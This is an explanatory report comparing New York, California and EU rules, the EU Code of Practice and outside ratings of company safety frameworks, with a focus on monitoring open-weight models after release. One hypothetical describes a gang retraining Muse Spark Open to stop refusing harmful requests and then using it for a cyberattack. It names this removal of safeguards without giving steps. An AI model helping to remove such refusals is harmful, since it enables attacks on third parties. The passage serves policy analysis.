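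New York's RAISE Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so the future of both states' acts is uncertain.

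None of the open models discussed here clearly counts as a frontier model under either act. The earlier estimates put gpt-oss-120b, Phi-4 and Muse Glimmer far below the threshold, and Muse Spark Open probably below it. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, according to its name, so it would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. That is possible only if reinforcement learning used an extraordinary amount of compute.

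Meta's definition of Frontier AI includes a capability criterion, so its framework probably covers Muse Spark Open even if the state's definition doesn't. In that case, it is unclear whether Meta could be penalised for breaking the framework's promise of a report on the model. The attorney general could argue that Meta has a legal duty to comply with its whole framework. Meta could answer that the act only requires a framework for frontier models as the state defines them, and that anything beyond this is voluntary. Meta's answer seems stronger, though no court is known to have ruled on the question.

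### What the European Union adds

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They applied immediately to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days later, but models already on the market, such as Phi-4 and Gemma 3, have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

For an open model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, these rules add nothing on monitoring or incidents. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence is excused from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. So the providers of gpt-oss, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer (all under Apache 2.0)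 need to do little more for these models than have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Muse Spark Open probably doesn't get even this relief. Its weights come under the Muse Model License, which according to Meta has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. This implies that others have to pay or ask permission. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't accept a licence as open if it limits commercial use in this way. The licence matters only if the model is below the threshold, because all the requirements apply to a model with systemic risk, whatever its licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

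The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's use as well as its development. It must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The act doesn't limit these duties to use on the provider's own servers. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the threshold is much lower than California's.

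Like Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3 Ultra could be above the EU threshold, which it would reach with only about 30 trillion training tokens. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models. Whether either model is on such a list is unconfirmed. A listing would mean that a regulator can ask what the model's developer does after release.

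#### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, criticised the EU's approach, according to TechCentral.ie. Nvidia wasn't among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025, and whether it has joined since is unconfirmed.

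The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with downloaded models better than any of the five companies' own documents. Signatories must monitor a systemic-risk model after it reaches the market, and many of the methods the Code suggests need no access to the company's servers. These include reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. To find serious incidents, signatories also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for "downstream modifiers" to report. These are people who have altered the model, and the companies' monitoring clauses omit them.

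Some of the wording in the frameworks also comes from the Code. OpenAI's six-monthly decision on whether to update its report, with all three exemptions, follows the Code closely. But the Code gives more reasons for an extra update than OpenAI's examples do, including near misses, incidents with similar models, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests. A newly published method of retraining a model could be such a development. The AI Office could therefore press a signatory to reassess a covered open model in a case that the company's own framework seems to leave out.

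Meta took wording from the Code too, despite refusing to sign it. It promises to update its framework when the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has suffered, and at least every twelve months. This wording is very close to the Code's rule on reassessing a framework, but the Code requires only a fresh assessment, which may not produce a new text. In this respect, Meta has committed itself to slightly more than the signatories.

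The reporting deadlines differ widely:

| Rule | What must have happened | When the first report is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred |
| EU Code, for signatories | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
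| EU Code, for signatories | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code, for signatories | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code, for signatories | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU act, for providers outside the Code | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" |

Suppose a gang retrains Muse Spark Open to stop refusing harmful requests and uses the altered copy to break into a European logistics company, causing $300 million in damage but no injuries. Even if California's act covered the model, Meta would not have to report the attack to the state, because the damage is below $1 billion. California also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that the gang directed step by step would probably fall outside that definition even if it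 caused $3 billion in damage.

In the EU, the same attack would plausibly count as serious harm to property. If Muse Spark Open is above the threshold, Meta has to report the attack without undue delay, while a company that had signed the Code would have 15 days. Meta can report the attack only if it finds out about it, and a reporting deadline doesn't help it do so.

#### Powers and fines

The AI Office can request documents, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it recalled an open model, official downloads in the EU would stop and companies that respect the order would have to cooperate, but copies people had already downloaded wouldn't be deleted. Firms that build on a model can prompt an investigation by complaining to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can do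 so by alerting it to a risk.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $6 billion, or 6,000 times the most that California can seek for one violation. But the fine would be for breaking the AI Act, and a broken promise in Meta's framework would only be evidence of a violation.

The public sees little of this process either. Under the Code, signatories send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Incident reports are confidential. The EU's rules for the period after release are therefore the strongest, but only in what they let officials find out.

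### How outside assessors grade the frameworks

Outside groups also check these frameworks. They can't fine anyone or demand documents, and for the most part they grade what companies have published.

METR's December 2025 survey of the frameworks then in use identifies the elements that the twelve published policies share and quotes the passages, without scoring the policies. One element is when and how often companies test, including after deployment. The method is good for finding gaps in wording, but it counts an element as present even if the clause is weak, and it doesn't check whether companies did what they wrote.

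The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded companies using evidence the institute had collected on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta D. No company got higher than C+. Microsoft and Nvidia weren't in the index. Meta's grade came before its 2026 framework, which promises far more reporting than the old one, so the grade is a poor guide to the current text. It is unconfirmed whether a later edition has changed the grades.

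SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses the most detailed method, comparing frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In its July 2025 ratings, OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. A fuller study by SaferAI researchers in December 2025 applied 65 criteria to all twelve published frameworks, including Microsoft's and Nvidia's, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (which includes continuous monitoring), and governance.

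The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. That could mean that the whole industry is far behind aviation, or that the researchers ask for things that don't suit AI yet, such as numerical limits on acceptable risk. Both are probably partly true. Either way, the result suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

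Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July 2025 that the Future of Life Institute's and SaferAI's assessments didn't take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair complaint about any rating based mainly on public documents, because a company may do more than it publishes, but it is a weaker defence of the promises themselves. If Google tests Gemma after release but neither publishes the results nor promises to, users have no more reason to rely on the tests than if they hadn't happened.

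None of these overall marks separates open models from hosted ones. A company could earn full marks for monitoring with a system that reads every request to its own servers, yet know nothing about how people use the models they download. The grades are therefore a reasonable guide to how seriously a company takes its framework, but not to what it will do about a copy on someone else's computer.

### Three levels of visibility

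Whether outsiders can detect a breach depends on the model as much as on the promise. If Microsoft skipped a six-monthly retest of a model above the EU threshold, the AI Office could find out by asking for the results. Microsoft's framework almost certainly doesn't cover Phi-4, so never retesting that model wouldn't be a breach.

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: a preparedness report for each Frontier AI release | Anyone | The report is missing, though lateness is hard to prove |
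| Meta: an updated report when a hosted model becomes open | Anyone | The report doesn't deal with attackers who retrain the model |
| Meta: a framework update at least every twelve months | Anyone, from April 2027 | The change log |
| Microsoft: channels for outside reports | Anyone | The channel is missing or doesn't work |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: publishing material framework changes within 30 days | Anyone in part, California's attorney general in full | Internal records show the date of adoption |
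| Microsoft: tests repeated every six months | A regulator, if the law covers the model | A request for the test results |
| OpenAI: a decision every six months on updating its report | The AI Office, for models under the EU act | The updated report, or the reasons for not updating it |
| OpenAI: legally required incident reports on time | The authority that should receive them | A victim, researcher or employee reports the incident first |
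| Meta: monitoring its chemical and biological safeguards | The AI Office, if Muse Spark Open is above the EU threshold; otherwise nobody | A request for records |
| Meta: using earlier incidents to judge the risk of a new model | Nobody, unless Meta describes it in a report | Meta chooses the incidents and their weight |
| Microsoft: reviews after serious incidents | Nobody, unless a regulator investigates | Microsoft doesn't promise to publish them |
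| Nvidia: periodic review of its risk assessments | Nobody, as far as its published documents show | Nvidia sets no date and promises no public result |
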